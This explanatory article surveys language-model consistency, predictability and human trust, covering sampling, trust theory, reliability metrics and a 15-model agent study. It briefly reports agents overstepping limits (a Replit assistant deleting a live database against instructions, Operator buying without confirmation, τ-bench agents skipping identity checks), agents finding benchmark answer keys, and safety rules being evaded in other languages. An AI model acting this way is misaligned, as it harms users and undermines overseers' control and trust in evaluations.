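# Consistency of language models and human trust

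## What it means to rely on a language model and to trust it

A language model is a computer program, fitted by its developers to a very large body of writing, that computes what is likely to come next in a given text. ChatGPT and Claude are language models that people use through a chat window. People use them to look up facts, draft contracts, write software and ask about symptoms, and they act on much of the output without checking it. The risk of doing so depends on the model's consistency and predictability as well as its accuracy. Consistency means giving the same or compatible answers when nothing relevant has changed. Predictability is the degree to which someone can tell in advance where a system will succeed and where it will fail. A model can be consistent without being predictable. For example, if it gives the same wrong date for a battle every time, a person asking for the first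 time still cannot foresee the error.

Most of the terms used to discuss trust in language models and reliance on them are older than the models. They come from philosophers writing about trust between people and from engineers studying autopilots and factory controls.

### How a language model produces text

The program splits the user's text, called the prompt, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. The program converts these scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random, a step called sampling. It adds the token to the text and repeats the process with the longer text as input, several hundred times for an answer of a few paragraphs. Each draw depends on all the earlier ones, so an unlucky draw near the start can change the rest of the answer.

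A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the model gives Canberra a score of 4, Sydney 3 and Melbourne 1, with everything else too low to matter. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%, so two people who asked the same question would get the same city only about 57% of the time. Halving the temperature raises Canberra's probability to about 88%, and doubling it lowers it to about 55%. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the token with the highest score instead of drawing at random. In principle the output should then never vary, but it still can, because tiny rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic may change which token scores highest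 when the scores are close. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the known sources of variation.

A low temperature makes a model's answers more consistent, but not necessarily correct. If Sydney had received the highest score, the model would have answered Sydney every time at a temperature of zero. The probabilities measure how likely a token is to come next in a text, and a common mistake can be a very likely continuation. Users don't see these probabilities, only a single answer that reads as smoothly as any other would have. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu note in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft synthesis of about 50 research papers, that variation between answers confuses users and makes checking harder.

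### Reliance and trust

Relying on a model means acting wholly or partly on its output without independently confirming that it is right. A nurse who pastes a model's summary of a patient's history into the file relies on the model much more than one who first reads the history herself and then compares the two. Trusting a model means expecting it to do well on a matter where its failure could harm the person who trusts it. This expectation may or may not be why someone relies on the model.

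Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, make the same distinction between trust and reliance. They reviewed several decades of research and found that different writers defined trust as a belief, an attitude, an intention or a behaviour. They organised these definitions with a scheme from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this scheme, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. Workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own skill can all affect whether trust leads to reliance, so how much people use a machine is an unreliable measure of how much they trust it.

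People often rely on others without trusting them. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier imagines a local shop where someone has deliberately poisoned food on the shelves. Customers who have nowhere else to go keep buying there. They no longer trust their fellow shoppers but rely on those shoppers' fear of the new security guards. They may also rely on the owner's interest in his profits while trusting him to wish them no harm. People also often trust something without relying on it. A driver may trust her navigation system but leave it off on the way to work because typing in the address is more trouble than it saves.

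A survey of 51,993 Americans suggests that many people consider AI competent at work they don't want it to do for them. YouGov asked the questions in November and December 2025, and Anthropic (2026), which develops Claude, published the results in June. Three quarters of respondents rated AI as good as humans or better at research, while nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own work, even on research tasks. These groups must overlap, so at least about a fifth of respondents think AI matches people at research but still don't want it in their job. Rating AI as competent is less than trusting it, but trust would normally rest on that belief.

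Baier defines trust more narrowly, as reliance on another person's good will, and describes it as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". Her example of reliance without trust is Kant's neighbours, who set their clocks by his walk. If he overslept, they might be disappointed, but he would not have let them down, since his regularity had nothing to do with them. The paper *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that Baier wrote "betrayed, or at least let down", which allows for milder failures, although later philosophers often credit her with the view that every breach of trust is a betrayal.

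On Baier's account, people can trust a language model only if it is capable of good will. Otherwise they merely rely on it, as Kant's neighbours relied on his regular walks to tell the time. Lee and See argue that automation in general has no intentions of its own, although it embodies those of its designers, and that people tend to attribute motives to it once it takes on human traits such as speech. Their definition of trust therefore leaves out good will. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a person or a machine, will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In this wider sense, people can trust a language model whether or not it is capable of good will.

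### Calibrated trust and its failures

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. They link overtrust to misuse, where people rely on a machine inappropriately, and distrust to disuse, where people reject a machine that would have helped. Their example of misuse at sea is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In a case of disuse, some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers, and the mills benefited less from the machines than they might have.

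Calibrated trust has to match how reliable a model is on the task at hand, not just how reliable it is overall. Lee and See also describe resolution, which is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability, and specificity, which is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. A user may correctly believe that a model is right about 90% of the time. If nearly all its errors are in legal citations, and she trusts it at 90% on both citations and spelling, her trust is right on average but too high for citations and too low for spelling.

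For language models, researchers more often speak of overreliance and underreliance. Passi and colleagues define overreliance as accepting incorrect output and underreliance as ignoring correct output. One can measure both by the percentage of correct output a user accepts and the percentage of incorrect output the user rejects. Ideally, both are 100%.

Such a count means judging people by hindsight. Passi and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example from a 2023 paper by Fok and Weld. A person is right 60% of the time at some task, and an AI system is right 99.999% of the time. Unsure of an answer, she accepts the system's, and this happens to be the one case in 100,000 where it is wrong. Judged by the outcome, she over-relied, even though any sensible policy would have had her accept the answer. Fok and Weld would judge the strategy instead: reliance is appropriate when users accept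 output on tasks where they can expect the system to do better than they would, and reject it where they can expect it to do worse. This seems right as a standard for people, and it also works better for output that is partly correct. But it is hard to meet, because users have to know beforehand, for each task, whether they or the system is likely to do better.

### What trust rests on

Lee and See sort the grounds for such expectations into three kinds. *Performance* is what the system does, including its record, reliability, and skill at the user's task. *Process* is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether it is being used for that. People infer one from another. Someone who has watched a system perform well may infer that its methods are sound, and someone who has read what the designers intended may infer that it will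 perform well. Trust based on several of these grounds tends to survive a setback better than trust based on only one.

A language model's performance, process and purpose each give a user only weak grounds for trust. Her own record of its performance covers only the questions she has asked and could check. Understanding the process, as described above, helps her see why answers vary but not which ones are wrong. The purpose of a general-purpose assistant is so broad that almost any use falls within it.

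An older line of work treats the grounds for trust as stages. In 1985 the psychologist John Rempel and two colleagues proposed that trust in close relationships starts with predictability, when one partner can anticipate what the other will do. It then moves to dependability, a judgement about the other's character, and finally to faith, which goes beyond the evidence. Bonnie Muir applied the sequence to machines in 1987. According to Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), her first stage is forming an accurate mental model that lets an operator understand and predict the system.

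Experiments have not supported the sequence. Muir and Neville Moray later had people run a simulated pasteurising plant and found the order reversed, with faith first and predictability last. Lee and See explain the reversal by noting that the operators had read a description of what the automation was for but had not yet seen how it performed. On this account, the three grounds are different kinds of evidence, and people start with whichever kind they have. Long, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, repeated the pasteuriser experiment twice, the second time with engineering students like the original participants, and found neither order. Dependability was the best early predictor of trust, and predictability and faith built up afterwards.

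None of these studies involved a language model, and they disagree with each other, so it is unwise to assume any fixed order for language models. Lee and See's explanation carries over fairly naturally, since a new user of a chat assistant has the maker's description but no history with it. Passi and colleagues report that users form their picture of such systems early and that it has lasting effects.

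### How far people depend on models

According to Anthropic's survey, about 6% of Americans used AI every day both at work and in private life as of late 2025. That figure understates dependence. Roughly a fifth of the people who worry about becoming dependent on AI expected significant disruption if it became unavailable the next day, as did roughly a third of those who do not worry, for a weighted average of about a quarter of the population. Among firms, Anthropic has announced that Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian technology company, will provide Claude to 50,000 of its employees in 56 countries and build products on it for clients in finance, healthcare and the public sector. This vendor announcement shows the scale of one firm's plans, but not how much anyone relies on the output.

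Unreliability was the most common concern among the Claude users interviewed for Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in 2026. A version of Claude interviewed 80,508 users in 70 languages over one week in December 2025. When asked how AI might develop in ways contrary to what they valued, 26.7% raised unreliability, a category that included invented facts, fake citations and the work of checking answers. Jobs and the economy followed at 22.3%, and loss of autonomy at 21.9%. One American respondent wrote of a permanent "fact-check tax", and a researcher described having been caught in answers that were "internally consistent, confident, and wrong".

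In a separate count, 37% of respondents mentioned unreliability as an obstacle to good decisions anywhere in the interview, and nearly four in five of those spoke from experience. Only 22% mentioned better decisions as a benefit. Nearly half of the lawyers had experienced unreliability first-hand, yet lawyers also reported the highest rate of actual benefit to their decisions.

Rabanser and colleagues cite the study as a sign that concern about reliability is widely shared. The study supports that only for users of one company's product who had found it good enough to keep using. Respondents named 2.3 concerns on average, so unreliability's top rank does not show that it was most people's main worry. Claude also sorted the answers into categories. In Anthropic's survey of the general public, which used a list of 20 harms, job loss ranked first, at 64%. The two surveys differ too much for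 a close comparison, but it would make sense if people who encounter errors more often were more bothered by them.

### When nobody reads the output

A person who reads a model's answer can still catch a mistake in it, but more and more output goes straight into other software. A language model agent is a model running in a loop with tools. A program carries out the model's output as commands, feeds the result back into the prompt, and repeats. The agent may edit files, query a database or place an order before anyone checks the output. If each step of a ten-step task succeeds 95% of the time, and the steps fail independently, the whole task succeeds only about 60% of the time.

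Rabanser and colleagues list some failures that followed, including a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without getting the user's confirmation as it was supposed to. Baier describes a similar failure by a babysitter who decides that the nursery would be better purple and starts painting. She treats trust as a relation with three terms, in which one party trusts another *with* some valued thing and leaves the other some discretion in looking after it. The babysitter acts in an untrustworthy way, however kindly he means it, because he has taken on more than the parents gave him. Baier thinks most people can pick up the limits of what has been entrusted to them. Someone who hands a task to an agent also needs to know whether it will keep within such limits.

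Average accuracy is not enough to decide whether to rely on an agent. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks can have the same score as one that fails at random. For example, two agents might each handle nine in ten customer requests correctly. The first always fails on refunds in foreign currency, so the firm sends those to a member of staff and lets the rest through. The second fails on a random tenth of requests, so the firm must either check everything or accept the errors. Rabanser and colleagues borrow a principle from safety-critical engineering that predictable failures are better than unpredictable ones, even if they are more frequent. Random failures are a nuisance when a person reads every answer, but when nobody does, the case for using an agent depends entirely on its failures being predictable.

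### The argument from uneven competence

*Establishing Trustworthiness* (2023), a position paper, starts from an old definition by David Hays, in which trust comes from knowing a thing's origin and its functional capacity. According to the paper, both kinds of knowledge are declining for large language models. The training data are vast and mostly undisclosed. Benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions, measure performance only on the tasks they contain, but people constantly use models for other tasks. The paper concludes that it is getting harder to predict where a model will work well. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, but Rabanser and colleagues evaluated 15 of them and found that gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

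Users without that knowledge go by what is in front of them. Passi and colleagues report that people often take the fluency, length and speed of an answer as signs of its accuracy. Together with the points above, this yields an argument for testing what models can do with language. It is a reconstruction, assembled from claims that different writers make separately:

1. People act on what language models write without checking all of it.
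2. They can do so safely only if they can foresee where the output will be right.
3. They make this forecast from the language that they have seen the model use.
4. A model's linguistic competence, the knowledge of a language that underlies its use, is uneven, so that good language in the cases people have seen is a poor guide to the cases they have not, and the forecast fails.
5. Tests designed to show whether a model has a given ability, beyond its success on familiar examples, can supply the information that casual use cannot.

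People who want to rely on a model safely should therefore use the results of such tests to correct the impression its language gives them.

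## Kinds of consistency and how they are measured

People call a language model inconsistent if its answer changes when a user repeats a question, rewords it, or switches from English to Spanish. They also call it inconsistent if its answers to two separate questions cannot both be true. Researchers test for each kind of inconsistency separately, and a model can do well on one test and badly on another. In *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) reviewed research from 2019 to 2025 and found no agreed definition of consistency. Some researchers define it to suit their own experiment, others define it very broadly, and some never define it.

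### Repetition, rewording, language and logic

Consistency under repetition means giving the same or compatible answers to an identical prompt. Researchers test it by sending one prompt several times and comparing the outputs. Novikova and colleagues warn that a high temperature setting makes a model produce tokens it would normally avoid, so the test may show more inconsistency than users would see in practice.

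Consistency under rewording, which most papers call semantic consistency, means giving compatible answers to prompts that have the same meaning. Testers paraphrase a set of questions by hand or with another program. The results are reliable only if the paraphrases preserve the meaning. "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan", an example from Rabanser and colleagues, mean the same thing. "Book me a cheap flight" and "book me the cheapest flight" seem almost as close in meaning, but an agent that books different flights for them may have followed both requests correctly.

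A model is consistent across languages if it gives compatible answers to the same question asked in different languages, such as Hindi and English.

Logical consistency concerns the answers to different questions. Novikova and colleagues take its rules from a 2022 paper by Jang and colleagues, and three of them come up most often:

- *Negation.* A model that accepts a statement should reject its opposite. It should not agree both that a bridge can carry a 40-tonne lorry and that it cannot.
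- *Symmetry.* Where the order of two items has no bearing on the answer, swapping them should change nothing. This holds for the question whether two sentences mean the same, but not for the question whether one follows from the other.
- *Transitivity.* A model that puts Ann's age above Ben's and Ben's above Cara's should also put Ann's above Cara's.

A tester can find this sort of contradiction without an answer key, because one of the two answers about the bridge must be wrong, whatever the bridge can carry. The same reasoning works for repeated questions with one right answer. If a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions twice and changes its answer on 30 of them, at least 30 of the 200 answers are wrong, so its accuracy is at most 85%. Agreement proves much less, because a model that gives the same answers both times could be right about all 100 questions or none.

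Novikova and colleagues also list kinds of consistency that aren't based on the rules of logic. One is moral consistency, where a model applies the same values across similar situations. Another is factual consistency, which in summarisation research means that a summary agrees with its source. Factual consistency is better treated as a form of accuracy, because it compares an output with a document rather than with another output.

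### Consistently wrong and rightly different

Consistency makes an error harder to catch by repeating the question, but easier to learn and correct for. Suppose a British cook asks a model to convert pints to millilitres, and the model always uses the American pint, which is about a sixth smaller. A new user cannot foresee that the answer will be wrong, and asking again will only give her the same figure. But a cook who has noticed the pattern can correct for it every time.

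In the unreviewed preprint *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, Lee and Park (2026) define consistency as how stable a model's answers and decisions are over repeated trials, and treat the quality of the decisions as a separate question. They point out that a model can also be accurate on average but unstable from one run to the next.

A model can also be right to give different answers when the context differs. An adult and a small child need different doses of a painkiller, and a model that gave the same dose for both would be dangerous. Varying the dose does not count as inconsistency, because the patient's age is relevant. But someone has to decide what is relevant, and the decision may differ for different parts of an answer. If a patient mentions that she is a nurse, a model might reasonably use more technical vocabulary, but it should not change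 its view of what her symptoms mean. A test that only compares the text of the two answers cannot distinguish appropriate changes from faults.

A model can also adapt correctly and still be hard to predict. The nurse may not know which details of her message affect the answer, and therefore which ones to include.

### Scoring repeated runs

For tasks that clearly succeed or fail, Rabanser and colleagues use a measure called outcome consistency. A tester runs each task several times and works out its success rate p, the share of runs that succeeded. The task then gets a score of (2p − 1)². The outcome consistency of the whole system is the mean of these scores over all T tasks:

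C = (1/T) Σₜ (2pₜ − 1)²

A task's consistency score is 1 if the system always solves it or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. If the system solves the task with probability p, the variance of its pass-or-fail results is p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of one quarter when p is one half. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives the score, 1 − 4p(1 − p), or (2p − 1)².

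Suppose two systems each attempt ten tasks five times. System A solves the same six tasks in every run and never solves the other four. System B solves each task in three of its five attempts. Both succeed in 60% of their attempts, but system A has an outcome consistency of 1 because every task scores 1. System B has an outcome consistency of 0.04 because each task has a success rate of 0.6 and so scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04.

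Two other measures make the difference between the systems easier to picture. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a system solves at least once in k tries, and pass^k is the share it solves in all k tries.

| Over the five runs | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 60% | 60% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |
| pass@5 | 60% | 100% |
| pass^5 | 60% | 0% |

System B is better for a programmer whose software tests show at once whether an attempt worked. She can run it five times on each task, keep an attempt that passes, and complete all ten tasks. It is much worse for an airline that lets an agent decide on refunds. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an agent that approves a request in three of five attempts and denies it in the other two, though the policy and facts are the same. Each customer gets only one attempt, so two people with identical claims may get different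 decisions, which could damage the airline's reputation and perhaps expose it to legal action.

Outcome consistency is only partly independent of raw accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it. For a given average success rate, the score is lowest when every task has that same rate, as with system B. This minimum is 0.04 at 60% accuracy, 0.36 at 80% and 0.81 at 95%. It also rises as accuracy approaches zero, so a system that fails at nearly every task will also look consistent.

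A small number of runs also makes an erratic system look more consistent than it is. If a system's true success rate on a task is one half, five runs can't split evenly between successes and failures, and the expected score is 0.2 instead of 0.

The formula replaced a faulty one in an earlier version of the study. The old formula gave every task with mixed results a score of 0, so solving a task in four runs out of five counted as no more consistent than solving it in three. It used a statistical correction meant for estimating a whole population from a small sample. For pass-or-fail results, the correction inflated the variance so much that the score fell below zero, and the formula then rounded it up to zero. Consistency scores from the earlier version are therefore too low to compare with the current ones. Four readers independently pointed out the mistake, according to Princeton's *AI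 Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard.

### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Identical prompts often get different answers even at a temperature of zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, attributes this mainly to how busy the server is.

Rounding differences can change which of two closely scored tokens a language model chooses. Computers store the numbers inside the model with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

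Thinking Machines found that the order of the additions varies with the batch size, the number of requests that the server processes together. Servers group users' requests to save time, and the software divides up its sums differently for small and large groups. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment, but not on the text of their requests. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because graphics chips do many calculations at once and add up the results in whatever order they finish. However, repeating one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip gave exactly the same result every time.

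To see how much this mattered, the team sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large model from the Qwen3 family at a temperature of zero. They got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The team then rewrote the calculations so that the order of the additions no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 texts were identical. This made the system slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

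LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) repeats the diagnosis for SGLang, another program for running language models. It also mentions a second source of variation, the cache where the program stores earlier results for reuse.

Thinking Machines counted 80 distinct texts from one prompt but did not report how many of them contradicted each other. The texts first split between Queens and New York City, which are both correct because Queens is part of the city. The fix helps only when the prompt is identical, so a user who rewords her question may still get a different answer.

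### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

The most detailed recent measurements come from Rabanser and colleagues, who tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from early 2024 to mid-2026. They ran each model as an agent with tools on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks things up in a database, and changes bookings or issues refunds. Another team had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26.

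Under their protocol, an agent attempted each task five times, then again with five paraphrases written by GPT-4o. In further runs, the testers made tools fail with a probability of 20% or changed the format of the data. They set the temperature to zero wherever they could. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, do not offer this setting, so the testers ran them on the provider's defaults. Results for these models may therefore include some random sampling that the testers switched off for the others, which makes older and newer models harder to compare fairly.

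Rabanser and colleagues conclude that outcome consistency is low in every model. Scores on Princeton's dashboard, which averages the two benchmarks, range from 0.55 to 0.87. The least consistent agent succeeded in about half of its attempts, and the most consistent in 79%.

Consistency follows accuracy only loosely across three models. The figures are for τ-bench alone and come from separate pages of Princeton's dashboard, *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Discrimination measures how well an agent's confidence ranks its successes above its failures, and random ranking would score 0.5.

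| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.761 | 0.411 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 0.567 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 0.720 |

Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, was consistent but mostly wrong. It failed four attempts in five, largely on the same tasks each time, and was nearly as consistent as GPT-5.2, which succeeded three times as often. Someone who had watched it attempt a task could usually have predicted the result of its next attempt at that task. For a new task, relying on its stated confidence was worse than ignoring it. Predicting failure every time would have been right about 80% of the time, but that would only help a user decide to avoid the model.

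From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, accuracy rose by 19 percentage points and outcome consistency by 0.034. With only 26 tasks, a single task going from mixed results to full agreement would raise consistency by about that much. The rise in consistency could therefore easily be due to chance, which less plausibly explains the rise in accuracy.

The agents varied both in whether they succeeded and in how they worked. Rabanser and colleagues compared repeated runs and found that an agent usually chose the same types of action but in a different order. On the dashboard, every agent scores higher for its mix of actions than for their sequence. For example, a coding agent might always edit files and run tests, but sometimes write the tests first and sometimes last. The result may be equally good, but a person reviewing the work, or trying to undo part of it, cannot rely on a fixed routine. The amount of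 computing agents used also varied widely between runs, especially on GAIA.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. A simpler explanation for at least part of this is that small models fail more, and a task that a model always fails counts as consistent. Rabanser and colleagues give this second explanation for why some models became more consistent as GAIA's tasks got harder.

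Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. On Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, the model's combined consistency score, which also covers actions and computing costs, is 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.61 on the other. Judging by the accuracy scores beside them, the lower figure is for GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues think τ-bench's narrower choice of actions may make consistent behaviour easier.

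The contrast between accuracy and reliability comes partly from the scoring. On the dashboard, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. A third of the reliability score measures robustness, the ability to keep working under altered conditions, and most agents were already close to the maximum there, which left newer models little room to improve. The flat results for outcome consistency are better evidence that reliability lags behind accuracy, because those scores had plenty of room to improve.

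The researchers also had to repair their own test after an audit showed that agents could find GAIA's answers. The folder of input files contained the answer key, some file names revealed which benchmark the agent was taking, and copies of the answers were available online. An agent that finds the answers in one run but not in the next will look inconsistent for reasons unrelated to its ability. The current results come from a version of the test that blocks these three routes to the answers.

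### Rewording

On the dashboard, 12 of the 15 agents keep at least 95% of their accuracy when tools fail, and the scores for changed data formats are nearly as good. Paraphrased instructions caused more trouble for many of them. Prompt robustness, which is accuracy on paraphrased instructions divided by accuracy on the original ones, ranges from 0.76 to 0.96. This may be because a crashed tool returns an error message, while nothing alerts an agent that has misread an instruction.

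An agent can get a perfect score on this measure and still be inconsistent on many tasks. Suppose that it attempts 100 tasks under two wordings and gets 80 right each time, but gets only 65 right under both. Then 15 tasks succeed only with the first wording and another 15 only with the second, so 30 results change even though the ratio of the two accuracies is exactly 1. GPT-5.5 and Claude 3 Haiku both have a prompt robustness of 1.000 on τ-bench, so paraphrasing did not lower their average accuracy, but they may not have solved the same tasks each time. Rabanser and colleagues also cap the ratio at 1, so the score does not show whether some paraphrases worked better than the original.

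Counting the flips would be more informative, but some would happen even if the wording stayed the same. If system B from the earlier example has a 60% chance of succeeding at each task, two runs of the same prompt will differ in outcome 48% of the time. To isolate the effect of wording, a tester has to run each version several times and check whether results differ more between wordings than between runs of the same wording.

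Some of the apparent sensitivity to wording may come from how testers mark the answers. Suppose a model replies "Canberra" to one wording of a question and "The capital is Canberra" to another. A marking program that requires an exact match will accept only the first reply, and the tester will record a change where a human reader would see none. Novikova and colleagues report that early studies of consistency compared outputs token by token, while later ones use measures of meaning. One of these, semantic entropy, groups answers that mean the same thing and measures how widely they spread over the groups. If a model names Canberra in four differently phrased replies and Sydney in a fifth, grouping by meaning gives two groups, one of which holds four of the answers, while comparing exact wording gives five different answers.

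The scoring method can also make a model look more consistent than it is. Lee and Park tested ways of stabilising models on Korean-language decision problems for students. Asking for replies in JSON, a standard data format with labelled fields, seemed to make a model's answers more alike. This gain disappeared when they compared only the contents of the fields, because the original measure had counted the shared layout as agreement in judgement.

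It is unclear how far the marking explains the results of Rabanser and colleagues. Paraphrases reduced accuracy most on GAIA, where several models lost a good deal, while most leading models handled them well on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this difference to the structure of the tasks. A slightly misread instruction in τ-bench still leads to one of a few valid actions, but in GAIA it may start the agent on a different web search, and later steps then build on the mistake.

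The marking could produce the same pattern. Success on τ-bench depends largely on the actions an agent takes, whereas GAIA requires an answer in a particular format. A paraphrase might lead an agent to give a correct answer in the wrong format. Having people re-mark the GAIA answers by meaning would help separate the two explanations. The structural explanation seems more likely to account for large drops, since an agent that searches for the wrong thing will usually get the wrong answer under either marking method.

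Researchers have found few ways to make models more consistent. Novikova and colleagues describe two main approaches. One trains models further on groups of equivalent questions and answers, and the other tries to bring a model's final answer into line with its reasoning. Lee and Park instead used a prompt that makes the model sort the information into facts, assumptions and values before deciding. With this prompt, newer models reversed a decision 6.9% of the time when shown their own earlier answer, down from 38.5%. Lee and Park do not claim that the prompt led to better decisions.

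### Predictability and safety in the same study

Rabanser and colleagues measured predictability by asking each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after it finished a task. They chose this method because people who use the leading models through the standard interfaces cannot see the models' internal probabilities. The measure is narrower than predictability in the ordinary sense, because a rating given after the work can help a user decide whether to check the result, but not whether to hand over the task.

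Newer models were noticeably better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. Claude models were the best calibrated. Discrimination, or how well confidence separates correct results from incorrect ones, improved on τ-bench but stagnated on GAIA and worsened in some of the newest models. An agent may therefore estimate correctly that it completes about 70% of its tasks without being able to identify which ones. Such an agent would be little help to a company that wanted to check only the doubtful results.

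Errors in a benchmark can distort these figures. When Rabanser and colleagues included the 24 faulty τ-bench tasks, the agents looked more overconfident, because a wrong answer key marks an agent as failing even when it confidently solved the task. Consistency scores showed no regular pattern. A wrong answer key turns a success into a failure in every run, so it does not by itself make the results vary between runs.

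Rabanser and colleagues measured safety by having another language model read the record of each run and look for broken rules, such as giving access to an account without checking the customer's identity. The newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The researchers describe most violations as low to moderate in severity. But ten of the 15 agents have a harm score of 0.50 or less on the dashboard, which means that when they broke a rule, the worst violation averaged about medium severity or higher. The researchers leave safety out of the overall reliability score because an average could make an agent look good even if it caused a catastrophe in one case out of 100. Because the judge was also a language model, these results carry some of the same uncertainty as the systems under test.

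### Consistency across languages

There is less evidence on consistency across languages, and it is older. Most research on consistency uses English, and Novikova and colleagues cite an estimate that 73% of the popular datasets for training language models are entirely or mainly in English. They also cite several studies from 2023 and 2024, which found that models' factual claims, answers to health questions, and political positions differed between languages. Users could also get around a model's safety rules more easily in languages other than English.

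One of these studies, by Qi and colleagues, suggests a reason. The researchers edited a model to give a new, invented fact, then asked about it in other languages. The less a language resembled English, the less likely the new fact was to appear in the answer. Apparently the model does not reliably store a fact once and then express it in whatever language the user prefers. If so, a user who checks an answer in English learns only a limited amount about the answer that someone else will get in Thai.

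A model's answers can reasonably differ between languages. Someone who asks for the emergency number in German probably needs 112, while someone who asks in English may well need 911. But language is a poor guide to location. A Spanish speaker in Texas who asks what to do about chest pain should not get worse advice than her English-speaking neighbour. Most users see answers in only one language, so this is the kind of inconsistency they are least likely to notice.

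The studies predate the current models, which may well do better. Newer studies that test models only in a language other than English, such as Lee and Park's in Korean, cannot show whether the same model would decide differently in English.

### Whether consistency is worth measuring

One objection to treating reliability as a separate goal is that a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway, so there is no need to measure both capability and reliability. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect model, which would succeed every time and could truthfully claim complete confidence. But current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, so it still matters whether their failures are predictable or random. Developers can also find the cause of failures more easily when a model always fails on the same tasks.

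The objection gets stronger as accuracy approaches 100%. At 80% accuracy, outcome consistency can lie anywhere between 0.36 and 1, so measuring it adds a lot of information. At 99%, the range is only 0.96 to 1. Rabanser and colleagues expect models to stay well below perfect accuracy because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. That gives researchers a good reason to keep measuring reliability, but it is less persuasive for users. Harder benchmarks do not change the task for someone who wants help with the same kind of spreadsheet every week. For her, a model may eventually become accurate enough that its consistency under repetition hardly matters. She would still need to know how it handles other wordings, since high accuracy on one set of prompts does not guarantee it on another.

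The second objection is that people don't always want consistency. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ten ideas every time would be useless, and an agent that always followed the same steps might get stuck where a more flexible one would try something else. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and suggest that users weight each measure to suit their purpose or leave it out. They also note that training a model for consistency could make it less likely to explore new strategies.

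Much of this objection disappears if consistency means giving compatible answers rather than identical ones. A tool that produces two different lists of names for a café has not contradicted itself, although it would score lower on a measure based only on sameness. Two different answers about whether the café needs a licence to serve alcohol do conflict, and that variety is of no use to the owner.

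## Changes during a conversation, between settings and after an update

Someone who has used a model for a few months usually has a fair idea of what it does well. That idea is based on the questions she asked, how she phrased them, and the version of the model she used. It may stop being accurate when a conversation gets long, when she uses the model for a new kind of work, or when the company that runs the model changes it.

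### When details arrive one at a time

People often start with a vague request and add details as they go. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of this by splitting each of 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. In one original instruction, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives his hourly rate, the target of 60 and the melting rate in later messages. A model that answers before it has the melting rate will probably say three hours. It then has to correct its answer to five hours, because eight snowballs melt every hour.

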